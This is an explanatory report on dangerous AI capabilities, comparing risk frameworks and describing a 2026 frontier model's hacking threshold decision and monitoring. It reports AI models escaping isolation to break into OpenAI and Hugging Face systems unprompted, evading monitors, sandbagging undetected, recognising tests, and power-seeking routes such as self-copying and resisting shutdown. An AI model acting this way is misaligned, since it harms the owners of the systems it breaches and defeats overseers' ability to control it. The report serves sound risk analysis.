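# Hacking, resource acquisition, persuasion and lobbying, and autonomous weapons as routes to AI catastrophe

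## What makes an AI capability dangerous

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause very large harm if people misused it or if the system itself pursued harmful aims. Hacking is the most discussed example. Writers on AI risk also worry about systems that can acquire money and computing power, sway people and governments, or operate weapons and robots. Most of these abilities have ordinary uses, and developers often make harmful uses possible without intending to. For example, a model trained to write good software can also find mistakes in other people's software, which is useful for hacking.

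Much of the vocabulary here comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities. In 2023 most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered a question and waited for the next one, and the paper treated serious hacking by AI as something future systems might be able to do.

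According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. Such a model can work as an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluation group METR assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made one that was hard to dislodge.

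Models like these are called frontier models. Shevlane and colleagues use the term loosely, for models that come close to or exceed the average ability of the best existing ones and also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Those differences matter because researchers understand new kinds of model less well. Lawmakers wanted a measurable definition, so California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on transparency in frontier AI, defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A fixed number will stop matching the frontier as technology changes, so the law also requires a state department to review the definition every year.

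### Capability, propensity and opportunity

A capability does no harm by itself, because harm also depends on the model's propensity and opportunity. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability, roughly, as a task the model would usually succeed at if it tried. Propensity is how the model tends to behave, including how likely it is to use a capability harmfully. Opportunity is the access and tools the model has in a particular setting, and how few obstacles it faces.

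Financial authorities already treat AI models able to break into banks as a practical problem. In April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting about the cyber risk from Mythos, a new Anthropic model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

A model causes harm only if it has the skill, the tendency and the access together. The tendency can be the model's own or a readiness to follow a user's harmful orders. For example, a bank loses nothing to a model that could break in but never tries to unprompted and refuses when a thief asks. It also loses nothing if the model would try, but runs on an isolated machine or under a monitor that halts the attempt. A model with an internet connection and a strong tendency to attack banks, but too little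 skill to get past the defences, leaves only some failed attempts in the bank's security records.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, makes the same division but calls the parts capabilities, propensities and affordances. Affordances include access to tools, computing power and physical systems, and the level of human oversight. METR uses the terms means, motive and opportunity, from criminal investigation, and counts a company's safeguards under opportunity.

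An AI system can be capable of causing harm without being inclined to do so. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with high communication skills but a low tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks than its skills alone would suggest. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests of what models choose to do under pressure, found that a model's general capability was largely unrelated to its propensity for unsafe actions.

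Capability and opportunity are harder to separate, at least for hacking, because a system that can break through barriers can give itself access that nobody granted. For example, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In the bank example, isolating the machine therefore protects the bank only if the model can't break out.

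### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm caused by people who use an AI system for harmful ends, and the system may work exactly as designed. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) separate the two by whether the main responsibility lies with the human who uses the tool or with the system's behaviour despite good human intentions.

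In the bank example, misuse is a thief directing a model to steal. It would be misalignment if the bank's own staff asked an agent to test one system for weaknesses and the agent broke into a second system, which they had placed off limits, because that made the task easier. An agent that gives too little weight to limits when pursuing its task could do this even if nobody involved wanted a crime and the agent had no hatred of banks or desire for money. In a sufficiently capable system, misalignment could end in loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the system.

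Breaking into a computer system takes the same skill whether a criminal is using the AI or the AI is acting on its own, so hacking ability appears in arguments about both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both routes for a single model, in which malicious people could use its hacking ability or the model could take unauthorised actions without a malicious user. The defences only partly overlap. Training a model to refuse criminal requests and watching for suspicious accounts does little about an agent that exceeds its authority during legitimate work. That risk calls for better alignment, and for monitoring and isolation that can contain the agent when alignment fails. These defences are also needed earlier, because a misaligned model can do damage inside the company developing it before any customer has used it.

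Removing hacking ability from AI models altogether would also weaken defenders. Yong (2026) notes in *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that frontier models reduce the expertise, time and resources needed for a sophisticated attack, but also help defenders find flaws and detect threats faster. A bank whose security staff could not use such a model would be more vulnerable to a thief who could.

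Grey and Segerie add a class of systemic risks that fit neither heading, such as a gradual concentration of power. These risks arise from the way many people and institutions adopt AI, and no single one of them is responsible. Shevlane and colleagues leave these risks out of their paper, arguing that testing a model reveals little about harms that depend so heavily on the society around it.

### Threat models and uplift

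To get from "this model can hack" to a claim about disaster, someone has to fill in the middle. A threat model does this: it is a step-by-step account of how an ability could lead to a particular harm, and who or what would cause it. (The EU code says "risk modelling", because "threat modelling" already has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity.)

A simple threat model for banking might begin with a criminal group that gains access to a capable AI model and uses it to find a flaw in software that many banks share. The group attacks several banks at once. Payments stop, the banks cannot restore their records quickly, and financially sound firms fail to pay wages. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports a letter from Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. Bailey urged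 firms to plan for disruption similar to the attack in this example, affecting several firms at once or a technology they share.

Writing out the steps shows where the scenario can fail. The developer may block the group's account, or the banks may fix the flaw in time or have good backups. Large-scale harm is also hard to cause. Shevlane and colleagues point out that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail. They also acknowledge that the exercise is limited because nobody can list every route in advance, especially for a system that may find routes its testers did not think of.

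Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the tools they already had. A model might help an experienced hacking group mainly by making its attacks faster and more numerous, while it might enable a beginner to carry out attacks for the first time. Measured uplift depends on the baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares what a novice can do with the model against what the same novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the company compared each model only with its predecessor, many small gains could add up to a large one without any single step looking alarming. Uplift also assumes that a person is using the system, so for a misaligned agent the relevant measure is how much it could do alone.

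### What counts as a catastrophe

Published definitions of catastrophe vary widely in how much harm they require. California's SB 53 has the lowest threshold. It covers a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Legislators chose the figure of 50, and a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives 100. The law counts a cyberattack only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal closely directed the model throughout would seem to fall outside that clause.

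OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit Californian and EU rules. The framework's threshold is nearly the same, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from one incident. The company's older *Preparedness Framework* also remains in force, but its bar for "severe harm" is much higher. An event must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which is more than a hundred times the newer framework's dollar figure. OpenAI explains that it set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

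Shevlane and colleagues set a higher threshold for deaths, defining "extreme" risks as those involving tens of thousands of lives lost or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage. They also count political harm that has no natural unit, such as a war between states or the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. EU law gives no death toll or dollar figure for systemic risk, and refers to effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That leaves more room for harms like a manipulated election, which might kill no one and destroy no property.

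All of these numbers are far from human extinction. Out of about 8 billion people alive, 50 deaths is one person in 160 million, and a single airliner crash can kill more. Even 50,000 deaths, which falls within Shevlane and colleagues' range, is one person in 160,000. Grey and Segerie call a risk "catastrophic" only if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, but still allows for eventual recovery. They call a risk existential if humanity could never recover its full potential, which includes extinction.

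Saying that a model poses a "catastrophic risk" can mean that it might help cause a very expensive bank robbery, or that it might contribute to the collapse of whole countries. Readers who have heard AI discussed alongside extinction are likely to assume the larger meaning, even when a company is reporting under California's definition. Proof that an AI system could do $1 billion of damage to a bank would meet that legal definition even if nobody were hurt, but it would be little evidence that AI could kill millions. Likewise, doubting that AI could cause extinction is no reason to dismiss the smaller disasters, several of which need only a few plausible steps.

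### Judging a model by its abilities

Shevlane and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. The rule does not depend on how likely misuse or misalignment is.

The reason for doing this is that nobody can yet measure propensity with much confidence. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) points out that models can reason about whether they are being tested, and can behave differently when they do. OpenAI built a simulated test with tempting targets outside the assigned task. With its production safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs, while OpenAI reports that Astra, the stronger hacker, never did. This is encouraging evidence about Astra, though it comes from a test environment. But Astra is also better than its predecessor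 at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and OpenAI found that it could sometimes evade those monitors when researchers told it to.

The same figures support an objection to the rule. It would give two equally skilled models the same label even if one attempted forbidden break-ins in half its tests and the other in none, although that difference affects how likely each is to cause harm. As abilities improve, the rule will also apply the label to every frontier model, so the label won't help anyone choose a safer one.

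The objection is right about probability, but it matters less if the label is used to decide when strict precautions become necessary. Shevlane and colleagues don't rule out releasing a highly dangerous model, but they ask for very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended. OpenAI roughly followed that pattern with Astra. The company put the model in its highest category for hacking because of what it could do, and delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the protections. It then released the model with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

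## Which capabilities are on the lists, and why the lists differ

Published lists of the abilities to look for when judging a model differ. Nearly all include hacking, and some include acquiring money, lobbying or controlling robots. OpenAI's list included persuasion until the company removed it in 2025.

The lists differ largely because they have different purposes. Philosophers and researchers wrote the earliest ones to work out how an AI system could take power from humanity. Companies and regulators wrote most of the later ones to decide what a developer must check and guard against, so these lists favour testable abilities.

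### Ways an AI could gain power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might have: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, and economically productive work. He explained how each would help an AI gain power. For example, it could use hacking to steal money and computing power, or to take control of military robots. It could use social manipulation to recruit human helpers, or to persuade the people guarding it to let it out. Bostrom singled out self-improvement because an AI that was very good at it could use it to gain the other five.

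Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, listed behaviours instead of skills in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His examples include an AI breaking out of a contained environment, getting money or extra computing power, making backup copies of itself, misleading people about its goals, manipulating politics, and taking control of factories or laboratories. Behaviours are easier to watch for than skills, because a company can notice an agent copying itself to another server but can't directly observe how good it is at strategy.

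The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours covered similar ground in a 2022 article, which gives seven techniques that a power-seeking AI could use:

- hacking
- gaining money, for example by theft, trading or selling products
- persuading or coercing people
- gaining broader social influence, which includes interfering in elections and helping with lobbying
- developing new technology
- improving its own capabilities
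- developing destructive capacity, which includes taking control of drones and other autonomous weapons

An AI could use destructive capacity without attacking, because a credible threat might be enough to get what it wanted. The article also warns that systems more intelligent than humans could find techniques nobody has thought of.

Shevlane and colleagues (2023) aimed instead to tell developers what to test. Their nine capabilities are cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (detecting, for example, whether the model is being tested), and self-proliferation (the model escaping and running copies of itself elsewhere). The list omits generally useful abilities such as browsing the internet, although a dangerous system might well need them.

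Making money falls under self-proliferation rather than having its own entry among the nine capabilities. A model might earn income from online piecework or from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and then use the money to rent computing power. The closest entry to lobbying is political strategy, which covers the planning and understanding of people needed to gain and use political influence. Weapons acquisition covers gaining access to existing weapons systems and helping to build new ones.

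### What regulators and companies list

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models, names four risks that every company signing it must assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. Signing is voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to sign because, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, EU regulators will assume that a company following the Code is complying with the EU's AI Act.

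The chapter also lists 14 model capabilities that could contribute to such risks, including hacking, manipulation, long-term planning, evading human oversight and controlling physical systems. Companies must look for risks beyond the four, and are meant to consider examples such as threats to economic security and democracy, and concentration of power.

California's list is shorter and does not include manipulating voters. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, counts a catastrophe only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

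Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for AI research and misalignment. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to a severe outcome, then asks what minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sorts capabilities into two groups. OpenAI tests for three "Tracked Categories" (biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement) and requires stronger safeguards when a model crosses a threshold in one of them. Five "Research Categories" get further study but have no thresholds. One of these is sandbagging, where a model does worse on a safety test than it would in real use.

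Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times. The May 2025 version set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automating AI research. It listed hacking as a capability to investigate but set no threshold for it. It left out persuasion because the company thought it was not yet well enough understood. Anthropic's compliance framework for California's AI law also covers hacking and loss of control.

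OpenAI's list may change soon. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had said its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI still applied the framework's hacking threshold to Astra in September.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, is organized by the stages of a model's life, from research to public release, rather than by capability, but it still gives some idea of OpenAI's priorities. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI investigates after release to find users involved in hacking, biological weapons, illicit copying of a model's abilities, or misbehaviour by the model itself. Persuasion isn't on this list,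 though OpenAI has investigated influence operations separately.

All these official lists cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in some form. The last column of the table omits these weapons because they are a separate subject from hacking, resource acquisition, persuasion, lobbying and autonomous weapons.

| List | Hacking | Money and computing power | Persuasion | Lobbying | Other weapons or robots |
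|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, as persuading states | Partly, through hacking and new technology |
| Carlsmith (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, as manipulating politics | Partly, as control of factories and laboratories |
| 80,000 Hours (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shevlane and colleagues (2023) | Yes | Under self-proliferation | Yes | Partly, as political strategy | Yes |
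| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Yes | For research only | Removed | No | No |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Under investigation | No | No | No | No |
| European Commission, four named risks | Yes | Indirectly, as power-seeking | Yes | Partly, as manipulating decision-makers | No |
| European Commission, 14 capabilities | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Only without human oversight | Only theft and extortion | No | No | Only murder and assault |
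| Google (April 2026) | Yes | No | Exploratory | No | No |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Yes | Under loss of control | Exploratory | No | Only murder and assault |

### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

The first version of the *Preparedness Framework*, in 2023, tracked persuasion. When OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, it decided to track a capability only if the risk it created met five criteria:

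- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path by which the capability could cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or could be built, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the framework's high bar for deaths, injuries or economic damage.
- **Net new:** the same outcome was not possible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker with the tools of 2021.
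- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a workable way to repair it.

Hacking fits these criteria fairly well. Researchers can give a model a practice network and see whether it breaks in, and an attack that stopped payments at many banks would do damage quickly. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but didn't say which criteria they failed. The most likely are measurability, severity and speed. An influence campaign may take months, its opponents can respond, and the harm from a changed vote is hard to measure in deaths or dollars.

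OpenAI argued that many of the problems with persuasion needed society-wide solutions, and said it would deal with them outside the framework. It pointed to its bans on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for state laws on tracing where AI-made content comes from.

Critics thought this was too little. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, objected that OpenAI was ignoring context, since persuasion can be especially dangerous for children or people under authoritarian governments.

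OpenAI's own wording partly supports the critics. The fifth criterion requires harm that is instantaneous *or* irremediable, so a slow harm still qualifies if nobody can undo it. If a country discovers a year after an election that manipulation decided it, the country may be unable to recover the lost year of government or reverse a war the winner started. OpenAI's argument about measurement is stronger, because a study with volunteers can measure how much a conversation changes their opinions, but not whether a campaign would swing an election in which the other side used the same tools.

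Google considered similar facts and kept manipulation on its list, though it labels its threshold exploratory. It also expects the harm to come more slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse, and it treats both as reasons not to require very costly security for persuasive models. Under the EU Code, speed and irreversibility strengthen the case for calling something a systemic risk, but neither is required. The three therefore differ more about whether a slow, hard-to-measure harm belongs in the same system as a cyberattack than about how persuasion works.

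### How manipulation came back

Harmful manipulation returned in May 2026, in the framework OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and EU rules. It is one of the framework's four risk categories, which match those named in the EU Code. California's law doesn't mention manipulation, so the category probably returned because of the EU rules.

Manipulation has returned only in a limited way. The framework describes three levels of capability, with examples of each, for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. For manipulation it has only a heading. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories, but is still at an early stage in working out how to assess manipulation. It also still thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The company now has to explain publicly what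 it does about manipulation, but it has not defined a level of persuasive ability at which it would hold back a model.

OpenAI's definition also emphasizes campaigns aimed at public opinion, giving influence operations and election interference as examples. The European Commission's version covers the targeting of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", which could include an AI system privately persuading a single minister. A company guided by OpenAI's examples could easily overlook this kind of persuasion, which is closer to lobbying.

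### How money became part of loss of control

Bostrom and 80,000 Hours both treated wealth as a route to power in its own right. The official lists now mostly include it as part of a larger worry about AI systems that escape human control.

OpenAI's 2023 framework had a category called "model autonomy". In 2025 OpenAI split it into AI self-improvement, which it tracks, and two Research Categories. One of those, "autonomous replication and adaptation", covers a model that could survive on its own, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep growing, while committing crimes that add up to severe harm. OpenAI thought the threat models for this category were not mature enough for tracking.

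The May 2026 framework includes the same idea under loss of control. OpenAI gives the ability to acquire resources "against active countermeasures" as an example of the highest level, where a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects. The category also includes theft and extortion by a model acting alone, in wording that closely follows California's law.

This is reasonable because most businesses want AI to help them make money, and a company can't treat every profitable model as a threat. An AI system that earns a million dollars for its owner is doing its job, but the same system would be alarming if it put the money into an account its owner didn't know about and used it to rent servers for copies of itself.

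But this approach leaves out people who become dangerously powerful with the help of obedient AI. If the owner of a trading system used it to buy up much of a country's economy, OpenAI's loss-of-control category wouldn't apply, because nobody would have lost control of the AI. The EU Code does give concentration of power as an example of a risk to consider.

### Why autonomous weapons are mostly missing

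None of the company lists has a category for autonomous weapons. The EU's entry on controlling physical systems comes closest among the official lists, and California's law would cover a killing by a model that acted without human oversight. Neither deals with a weapon that an army deliberately buys and uses.

Part of the explanation is that the EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a code written under that act is unlikely to include rules about weapons. Governments have instead discussed autonomous weapons as an arms control issue, mainly under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

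The company lists also mostly cover what a general-purpose model might do if misused or acting on its own. They include biological weapons because a model could give a small group knowledge it would otherwise lack. A government doesn't need that kind of help to get armed drones, since it can order them from a manufacturer.

A company without a weapons category can still test for part of the danger from autonomous weapons by testing for hacking. OpenAI lists attacks on military or industrial systems as one way the most advanced hacking ability could lead to catastrophe. But hacking tests would miss the case where a military connects a general-purpose model to its weapons with the developer's agreement, since no one would need to hack anything.

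### Overlapping categories

The lists mix skills such as hacking, resources such as money, and situations such as loss of control, which several skills could bring about. Some entries are therefore means to others. An 80,000 Hours article uses the 2022 theft of $624 million from the Ronin Network, a cryptocurrency system, as an example of hacking, but it would work just as well as an example of gaining money.

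OpenAI's research category on replication covers only severe harm that a model could cause without using a capability the company already tracks. If a model paid for its servers by breaking into bank accounts, OpenAI would count that as hacking, which already has thresholds and safeguards. This avoids counting one danger twice, but it also makes resource acquisition look like a smaller problem than it is, because hacking may be one of the easiest ways for an AI to get money or servers it wasn't given.

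Persuasion overlaps with hacking too. Another of OpenAI's Research Categories, long-range autonomy, includes "social engineering" (tricking people into giving access or information). OpenAI therefore still studies whether a model could trick a bank employee into revealing a password as part of a long cyberattack, though it no longer tracks whether the model could change the minds of a million voters.

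The EU Code deals with overlap by separating causes from results. Its 14 capabilities are possible sources of risk, its four named risks are outcomes, and one capability can contribute to several outcomes. The ability to acquire money or computers is not among the 14 capabilities, although the European Commission lists computing power among the things a model may have access to and power-seeking among its possible tendencies. The list of capabilities is explicitly open-ended, so a company could add this one.

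Overlap does little harm when people use the lists as checklists, but it causes trouble when they assess each entry as a separate risk. Shevlane and colleagues expected the most dangerous scenarios to combine several capabilities, and noted that a model can get a missing skill from its user, hired workers or another AI system. For example, a model that is poor at persuasion could pay a person who is good at it.

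### What a list of testable risks leaves out

A list can depend heavily on what a company is able to test. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons out of its tracked group in 2025, although they are as severe a danger as any on the list. One reason it gave was about how likely the harm is: anyone building a bomb would also need material and equipment that are very hard to get. The other was only about what OpenAI can find out, since much of the necessary knowledge is classified and the company cannot fully study the risk by itself.

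Requiring a test is still reasonable for some purposes, because a threshold can't trigger safeguards if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, and a vague threshold would let a company announce whatever result it liked. But OpenAI's three Tracked Categories are not a complete list of the dangerous things its models might do.

The EU Code allows more for missing evidence. It asks companies to apply the precautionary principle, under which a lack of good evidence is not a reason to ignore a serious risk, and to consider how fast models are improving and spreading. This keeps manipulation on the list while researchers work out how to measure it. It also gives companies less guidance about when to stop, because there is no obvious point at which an unmeasured risk becomes too high.

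Shevlane and colleagues listed political strategy separately in 2023, but none of the official lists has kept it as a category. They suggested that performance in forecasting competitions on world affairs could be one sign of it. But forecasting well is very different from getting a law changed, and a realistic test would need real politicians or a very convincing simulation of them. Its absence from the official lists reflects how hard it is to test, and is not evidence that AI systems are bad at it.

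## How a capability is tested and judged

To find out whether a model could cause a catastrophe, testers give it tasks that resemble steps towards one, because they can't let it try to cause one. They compare its results with what people can do, and use the results to decide which precautions the model needs.

Testers choose tasks based on the threat model. To imitate the steps of the bank attack safely, they can ask the AI model to look for flaws in a copy of a real program, build an attack on a flaw that is already public, or break into an isolated practice network.

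Testers also try to draw out the model's best performance, a process researchers call elicitation. A model that fails at first may succeed with clearer instructions, better tools or ten more attempts. If a model refuses to attack anything, testers can't tell whether it could have, so they often switch off some of the safeguards. OpenAI plans to run quick tests often and slower, deeper studies occasionally to check that the quick tests are working.

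A test score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Solving half the tasks is alarming if professionals solve only a tenth of them, but much less so if any student with a search engine could do as well. Testers can compare an agent working alone with human experts on the same task. To measure uplift, they compare people who have the model with similar people who don't.

The developer then checks the results against a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has promised to add safeguards or stop. The promise has to come first because a company that has already spent heavily on a model has a strong reason to find the results reassuring. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

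### OpenAI's thresholds for hacking

OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against fairly well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that would be useful in a real attack.

A model is Critical if, with tools but "without human intervention", it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. A model is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

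In OpenAI's framework, the High level mostly covers more of the attacks that already happen, while the Critical level covers attacks with no real precedent. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards that would be good enough.

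This wording leaves "many" undefined, and OpenAI decides which systems count as hardened. A model that could break into four out of ten well-protected systems might or might not meet the threshold.

### The Astra decision

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its then-unreleased model Astra. Tests over the previous few days had shown large gains in hacking and agentic programming. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

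The company put Astra work under stricter security, with isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and paused any Astra work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

Some of that summer's pauses were responses to the Hugging Face break-in, not to Astra's test results. Immediately after the break-in, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any work in which they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*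 (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

In the new monitoring system, automated detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems that review the model's actions and reasoning. The most serious alarms page OpenAI's staff, who are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored.

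OpenAI kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. On September 1 it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, partly because the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

Most users got a version of Astra with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities. A small group of testers got access to those abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to people doing defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI had also trained Astra to resist attempts to trick it into giving prohibited help with hacking. In testing, it refused 91.5% of these attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because it doesn't refuse them all, OpenAI also uses separate systems to detect misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers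 risky.

Another monitor watches Astra's tool use and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

Some Astra training and testing continued throughout August, so the halt was incomplete and OpenAI may have broken its own rule. OpenAI could reply that on August 7 it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and that the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Both replies are fair readings of the text, but they leave much up to OpenAI, which wrote the threshold, decided when Astra had crossed it, and decided when the safeguards were good enough to continue.

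OpenAI paused again after the release. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

### What "cannot rule out" means

OpenAI did not know on August 7 that Astra was Critical. It added precautions because it couldn't show that Astra wasn't.

Failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. If Astra had failed to break into the browser, it might still have succeeded with a better prompt or tool, and criminals might have been the first to discover that. A model could also be failing on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in tests without detection when researchers told it to. The *Preparedness Framework* tells testers to find a way around sandbagging or else assume that the model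 is about as capable as it could plausibly be.

Passing a test doesn't prove that a model would cause real harm either. A practice network may have no security staff to notice an intruder and disconnect the machine. Stopping payments at several banks also takes much more than breaking into a browser. Astra's results show that it can carry out one of the hardest steps in the threat model. Whether an attack would then succeed depends on who has access to the model and how well the banks respond.

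Acting before proof can put expensive restrictions on a model that turns out to be harmless, and a company with poor tests might never be able to rule out a dangerous capability. But the alternative is to wait for clear proof, and for a hacking model the clearest proof would be a successful attack. In this case, further tests confirmed OpenAI's doubt after 25 days.

### Models that recognise a test

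A model's ability to recognise a test undermines tests of propensity more than tests of capability. The model has to hide a skill to spoil a hacking test, but it can spoil a test of whether it respects limits just by behaving well while it thinks someone is watching.

METR (2026) raised this concern in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may be aware of testing more often than the company believes.

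OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an attempt to measure the problem. OpenAI searches the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and separately counts cases where the model acts on those thoughts in a way that undermines the test. This method can detect only what the model writes down, and Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to stress that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. That caution applies to the simulated test in which Astra never pursued forbidden targets.

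Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they got into real companies' systems. A model that learns to treat strange situations as tests could therefore be more dangerous when one is real.

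### Tests that become too easy

Once every new model gets nearly full marks, a test can't distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Astra scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.

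According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document, Anthropic's best set-task tests of whether AI could automate research had also become too easy, and the company was less sure than before that the risk was low. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a METR study of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

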